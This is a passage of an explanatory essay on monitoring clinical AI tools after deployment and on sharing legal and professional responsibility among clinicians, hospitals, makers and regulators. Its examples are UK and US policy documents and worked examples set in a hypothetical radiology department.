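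Software updates are a harder problem. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. This is much faster than another trial and could show whether a new version would have given low scores to cancers the old one flagged. It can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, so a hospital would still have to monitor recall rates and interval cancers after each update.

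## Monitoring the system in use and assigning responsibility

Suppose five radiologists at the invented hospital each review 2,000 chest X-rays a year. The software wrongly labels about ten of each radiologist's X-rays "normal" every year, or two or three every three months. Then the hospital installs a new X-ray machine whose images look slightly different, and the software starts to miss twice as many abnormalities, about five per radiologist every three months. Even a radiologist who catches and counts every miss can't conclude much from this, because with the old machine five or more would have occurred by chance in about one three-month period in nine. But somebody who adds up all five radiologists' corrections will find about 25 instead of the usual 12 or 13, an increase that would almost never happen by chance.

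Reviewing films one at a time is therefore a poor way to monitor the software, however careful the radiologists are. The hospital has to decide who will tally the results across films, and who will be responsible for the consequences if nobody does.

### What to watch and who can see it

| What to watch | Who can see it | What a radiologist reviewing single films sees |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides: how often radiologists change the label | The hospital, from the log | Their own corrections |
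| Missed errors: abnormalities that the software and the radiologist both missed | Anyone who can link old reports to later diagnoses, such as the hospital or a cancer registry | Nothing, because the film looked normal |
| Drift: accuracy that changes over time | The hospital, if it compares one period with another | Occasional mistakes that look like any others |
| Incidents, such as a label attached to the wrong patient's film | The hospital sees its own; the maker and the regulator can compare hospitals | Perhaps one in a career |
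| Differences between groups of patients | The hospital, or several hospitals together if the groups are small | A few patients from each group |

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If radiologists catch every miss, the hospital's log will contain 50 changes from "normal" to "abnormal" a year. If the number falls to 20, either the software has improved or the radiologists have stopped looking closely. To find out which, the hospital could slip in some films with a known answer, or have another radiologist reread a sample without seeing the labels.

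The reasons for overrides are also useful. Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia, told the digital health news site Pulse+IT that the feedback loop from clinicians' overrides was one of the most valuable governance mechanisms for the organisation's AI-enabled triage service. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS) in England, advises hospitals to document why clinicians followed or overrode a recommendation.

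An abnormality that nobody noticed will not be in the log, so the hospital has to work backwards from later diagnoses. Once a year, it could list everyone who has developed lung cancer and reread their chest X-rays from the previous two years. This is slow, and the supplier may have updated the software in the meantime. NHS Resolution therefore also wants hospitals to record which version of a tool they used and when.

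Drift can occur even if nobody touches the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, lists possible causes, including changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment and the way staff code data. It suggests tracking missing values and calibration as well as accuracy. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease.)

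NHS Resolution also advises hospitals to set thresholds for drift and to control who may change them. The invented hospital might investigate whenever radiologists correct more than 20 misses in three months. This rule would raise a false alarm about once in 15 years and detect a doubling of the miss rate within three months about four times out of five. Without control over who may change the threshold, a manager who found the investigations a nuisance could raise it to 40.

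Some incidents are too rare for a single hospital to recognise a pattern. If the software attaches a label to the wrong patient's film once in 100,000 films, a hospital that processes 10,000 films a year will have one such incident every ten years on average. A maker that supplies 200 similar hospitals could hear of 20 a year, if staff notice and report them.

It is unclear how many hospitals monitor AI systems in use, which some researchers call "algorithmovigilance" by analogy with monitoring medicines for side effects. The blog post *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The post's title overstates this evidence, because researchers may leave such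 arrangements out of a paper, and analysts or safety staff can do much of the monitoring. Still, the finding suggests that continuing oversight gets less attention than the launch.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have issued guidance on using AI responsibly. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), hospitals are asked to report AI activities and adverse events to their governing board, but the guidance may be aspirational for many of them. The Joint Commission has not made it a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need in order to bill insurers. For now, the guidance may matter most in court, where it could affect how judges assess a hospital's conduct.

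### The clinician as a "liability sink"

*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* argues that clinicians may absorb the legal liability for AI recommendations that they neither fully understand nor control, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a computer chip. Their role shrinks to a "sense check" on the AI, but they remain accountable for the decision. The paper adds that this could affect clinicians' experience as "second victims", a term for staff who suffer distress after a patient comes to harm.

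Human-in-the-loop encourages this by making one person easy to blame. The radiologist signs every report the invented hospital sends out. The supplier and the manager sign none of them, even though the supplier may have known that the software misses nodules behind the heart and the manager may have allowed only 30 seconds to read each film.

Liability can also distort a clinician's review of AI output. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, The BMJ, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care, but overriding it means documenting and justifying the decision not to do a biopsy. The doctor may then be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

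Suppose an AI system flags 100 patients for possible cancer, and three of them have it. A doctor who overrides every flag spares 97 people a needless biopsy but misses three cancers and risks three lawsuits. If the doctor accepts every flag instead, all three cancers are found and there is hardly any risk of a lawsuit, but 97 people have needless biopsies. Patients might reasonably prefer either policy, but the risk of lawsuits gives the doctor a personal reason to accept every flag.

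Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that nobody can rely on a clinician in the loop as a failsafe. Doing so means expecting people already working at the limits of their time and attention to also detect errors in complex software. The paper somewhat overstates the EU's position when it says the EU recommends that clinicians review and approve outputs. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which need not mean approving each result. But the main point holds wherever a hospital has no other safeguard. The paper notes that emergency departments often use unregulated, locally developed risk scores, and that generative AI in primary care is often unregulated too, so doctors may be using tools that have had no outside assessment.

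How much an individual doctor pays depends on the country and the employer. In July, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that clarifies how existing law applies to new technology, published a statement on AI harms. The law firm Clyde & Co's analysis, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), explains that NHS trusts, which run hospitals, owe patients a duty of care that they cannot delegate. A trust is therefore unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the AI was defective. It is also liable for its employees' negligence. NHS Resolution's schemes cover such claims, so taxpayers usually pay. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* points out that clinicians in private practice have to arrange their own cover. An NHS radiologist therefore carries less financial risk than the word "sink" suggests, though a professional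 investigation could still end their career.

Under English law, a clinician is generally not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion would support their actions and that opinion withstands logical analysis. Clyde & Co's lawyers warn that failing to oversee an AI tool, or not understanding it well enough, could count against a clinician, but so could not using one. The statement gives the example of a radiologist who declines to use a system that is good at finding tumours.

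The patient may have nobody to claim from. If a clinician reasonably relied on AI output that was wrong, a court may find no negligence. The patient could then try to sue the maker under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers defective products, but software sold on its own may not count as a product. The Act might cover an X-ray machine with built-in AI but probably doesn't cover a chatbot. There is no relevant case law yet, so it is hard to predict how a court would reconcile the trust's duty with the clinician's reasonable conduct.

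### Sharing responsibility among makers, hospitals and regulators

A human-centred approach looks at everyone whose decisions shape what happens to patients, so it spreads responsibility more widely. One way to divide it comes from Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors and so has an interest in the answer. It argues that responsibility should rest with those best able to control or reduce a risk. For the X-ray tool, this might mean:

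| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The maker knew that the software missed nodules behind the heart and didn't tell the hospital | The maker |
| Nobody checked the software's accuracy after the new X-ray machine arrived | The hospital |
| The rota allowed 30 seconds a film | The hospital |
| A radiologist with enough time and information signed without opening the film | The radiologist |
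| Twenty hospitals reported the same fault and nobody connected the reports | The maker and the regulator |

If responsibility simply followed the signature, the radiologist would answer for every missed tumour in the table.

But a missed tumour may have several of these causes. Suppose the nodule was behind the heart, the machine was new and the radiologist had 40 seconds. The maker can blame the rota, the hospital can blame the software, and the regulator can reply that it assessed the product correctly two years ago. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this kind of gap an "accountability vacuum", meaning that organisations have not clearly assigned responsibilities or do not carry them out in practice, even though there may be applicable law. Agyei separates legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, which is useful because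 settling one leaves the others open. For instance, a court can order a trust to compensate a patient without anyone fixing the software.

The Spanish bioethics committee, Comité de Bioética de España (2026), warned in a joint opinion with its Portuguese and Italian counterparts that Europe's separate rules on data, devices and AI could fragment governance and leave gaps in enforcement and liability. Luckraj makes a similar point about hospitals, where technical, operational and clinical leaders often share responsibility and the ambiguity becomes a risk to patients.

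The practical remedy is to assign each duty to a named post. The hypothetical hospital could keep a register of its AI tools, listing the current version, the date of the last review and the person responsible for each. The head of radiology could be required to compare corrections every three months and have the power to switch the software off. If that post is vacant, the chief executive would take over. A clause such as "all stakeholders share responsibility for safety" would be as hard to enforce as a requirement to be human-centred.

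### What could replace the clinician's check

*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, by University of Michigan law professor W. Nicholson Price, divides the governance of medical AI into three levels. Central governance includes review by the FDA and accreditation bodies. In local governance, a hospital tests a product in its own setting. Individual governance is left to the clinician treating the patient.

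*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, summarises Price's argument that each level of oversight passes unfinished work down to the next. Central review can miss faults that depend on the setting. One algorithm for detecting pneumonia did well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. Central bodies may also lack basic information. The racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. Hospitals could test for such problems, but many smaller or poorer ones lack the staff and equipment, so they rely on clinicians.

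The clinicians then have to spot errors, notice bias and adjust for the patient's situation. Price says they are badly prepared for this. Many know little about AI, and they are prone to automation bias and short of time. Teaching may help with the first problem, but probably not the other two. Studies have found that clinicians often fail to identify flawed models even when they have tools meant to explain the output.

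Price wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear, limited roles in the short term, with training and support. In the long term, he wants developers to test products with minimal oversight by clinicians, so that the products can be used in places with little medical expertise. Experts would then audit random samples. The 2018 trial of eye-screening software was roughly such a test, since the software had to find the disease without a specialist's help.

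Price's audits would work much better if hospitals pooled them. A hospital that rereads 150 of its 3,000 automatically released films a year would find a wrongly released one about once in ten years. Together, 100 such hospitals would reread 15,000 films a year and find about ten that were wrongly released. But pooled results could hide a fault at one hospital, such as a new machine whose images the software misreads, so each hospital would still need its own checks.

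Abulibdeh et al. go further in their Lancet article, calling human-in-the-loop oversight more symbolic reassurance than real protection. They also argue that AI can amplify existing inequalities on a scale no single clinician could, and that current governance holds individuals responsible while hiding the part institutions play. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it. Their three proposals differ greatly in how far they would replace the clinician's check.

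In **co-reasoning**, the AI would contribute to a discussion among clinicians, which adds to their work instead of replacing it. If three clinicians discussed each of the invented hospital's 500 abnormal films for five minutes, the discussions would take 125 hours of staff time a year, which is probably manageable. Discussing all 10,000 films would take 2,500 hours. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the article's own observation that oversight based on constant human availability is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very large numbers of patients. It seems best suited to difficult cases in well-staffed hospitals.

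**Community-owned governance.** Communities would have the authority to suspend harmful systems, a form of human-in-command. A panel of local patients with this power might have stopped the skin-lesion service when older people began to disappear from it, which no reviewing dermatologist could have noticed. But the panel would need figures by age group and somebody to explain them. The hospital or the health ministry would have to pay for this without controlling the panel, and would also need spare capacity, since suspending the software sends every patient back to the ordinary queue. It is unclear whether anyone could hold the panel's members responsible if they saw a worrying figure and did nothing.

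Under **institutional liability**, the organisations that design and deploy AI would bear more of the responsibility. This could improve tumour detection indirectly, because a hospital that had to pay for missed tumours would have a stronger reason to look for misses. Makers and hospitals would pay first, through damages and insurance, and would pass at least some of the cost on to patients, insurers or taxpayers. Taxpayers already pay for most NHS claims, so the change there would be recovering more of the money from makers.

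Cost may explain why hospitals keep relying on clinicians. Suppose monitoring takes an analyst one day a week, or about 350 hours a year. A hospital with 10,000 films a year spends 500 hours reviewing them, so replacing the review with monitoring would save time. A hospital with 1,000 films spends only 50 hours on review, but monitoring would still take about 350 because the analyst has to prepare much the same reports. For the small hospital, having a radiologist review every film is much cheaper, even if it catches less. Ten small hospitals could share an analyst, but someone would have to organise and fund this.

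### Britain's National Commission

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, set up a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare in September 2025. A year later the commission published its report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (MHRA, 2026), whose foreword calls its approach "people-centred rather than tech-centred". The report recommends sharing responsibility among makers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators, as one might expect from a human-centred approach.

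HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the commission's recommendation that contracts between makers and providers set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that frontline staff do not carry "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Makers would report on their products' performance more regularly, with a process for reporting any decline, and could face fines for breaking the law. The commission also wants improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in Britain report problems with medicines and devices. In its earlier research, 65% of respondents thought more needed to be done to monitor products on the market.

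The official release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, compares the plan to authorise new models in stages to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. HTN adds that suitable routes could include partnerships with providers that can show they are ready for AI. Such partnerships make sense for safety, but the early evidence would come from well-equipped hospitals, and a product that works there may do worse in a small hospital with an old X-ray machine.

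The recommendations also cover user-centred design, according to HTN. Better design could reduce errors caused by confusing screens, though it can't give radiologists more time.

The National AI Commission recognised that clinicians could become a liability sink, and said that they should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. Medical Protection welcomed this but complained that the report made no specific recommendations for updating product liability law. The omission is a little surprising, since the commissioners had agreed at an earlier meeting, according to the minutes, that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption. In the commission's defence, product liability law covers far more than medical products, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, already planned to review whether the definition of a product should include software. Until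 Parliament changes the law, hospitals have to rely mainly on contracts. NHS Resolution advises them to require makers to hold enough indemnity cover and to agree in advance how a hospital can recover its costs.

On 6 October, the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, as MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports, and promised a timetable by spring 2027. The next phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing regulatory approaches on real products, will focus on monitoring devices after launch. Accepting a recommendation to share responsibility does not settle how to share it, so the timetable and the model contracts will matter more than the announcement.

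### American doctors, developers and the FDA

Organisations representing US healthcare providers have asked the FDA to place more responsibility for generative AI medical devices on the companies that make them. Responding to the agency's discussion paper on generative AI, they argued that these companies should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

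The providers would benefit from this, but their argument has merit. A hospital can test X-ray software on 1,000 of its own films, but it can't test a chatbot on everything a patient might type. The maker also decides when to change the model. The FDA can require makers to test and monitor their products, but American courts mostly decide who compensates an injured patient.

In a brief published shortly afterwards, the AMA spread responsibility more widely. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the AMA assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, and argues that each must answer for its part. Physicians therefore keep duties of their own, which is hard to dispute when a doctor has ignored an obvious error.

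Developers can reply that they don't control the rota, the X-ray machine or staff training, and often never learn what happened to the patient. The developer is usually best placed to correct the software, but the hospital holds the records that would reveal the fault. A developer that is liable for everything might charge more or avoid small hospitals, whose equipment and staffing it knows least about. A developer could reasonably accept liability for the software's performance within its intended use, on condition that the hospital reports errors and sends it the results.

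Some developers also defend the clinician's check as part of a larger system. Satya Raghuvanshi of Accurx, a British company whose software drafts consultation notes, told Healthcare Management that the company reviews a random sample of notes every month and feeds any problems back into the product (*'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*). Clinicians still sign off every note before it enters the record. The two checks complement each other because the doctor heard what the patient said, while the company can see if the software has misheard the same drug name in 40 clinics. But the sign-off could still turn the doctor into a liability sink if the contract makes them responsible for anything the company's sample misses.

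### What the clinician knows about the patient

The best argument for keeping a clinician involved is that the clinician may know things about the patient that no monitoring system records. Suppose the X-ray software correctly flags a shadow on the lung of a 92-year-old woman who has told her family doctor that she wants no more tests or treatment. A scan would be the usual next step, but it would be wrong for her. An audit of the software would count the flag as a success, and only someone who had talked to her would know not to order the scan. The paper on liability sinks makes a similar point, that clinicians are at their best when they respond to patients' preferences and make decisions with them. It raises the concern that checking the AI will leave less room for this.

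Patients seem to value it too. Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, told Healthcare Management that patients want AI to support clinicians instead of replacing them, and want clear accountability if things go wrong.

This argument supports involving the clinician who knows the patient, even if someone else signs the report. The radiologist has probably never met the 92-year-old woman and has only the referral note. The invented hospital could make the radiologist responsible for reading the film properly in the time allowed, and the family doctor responsible for deciding with the patient what to do about it. The hospital would be responsible for noticing when the software's accuracy falls, and the maker for investigating and correcting the fault.
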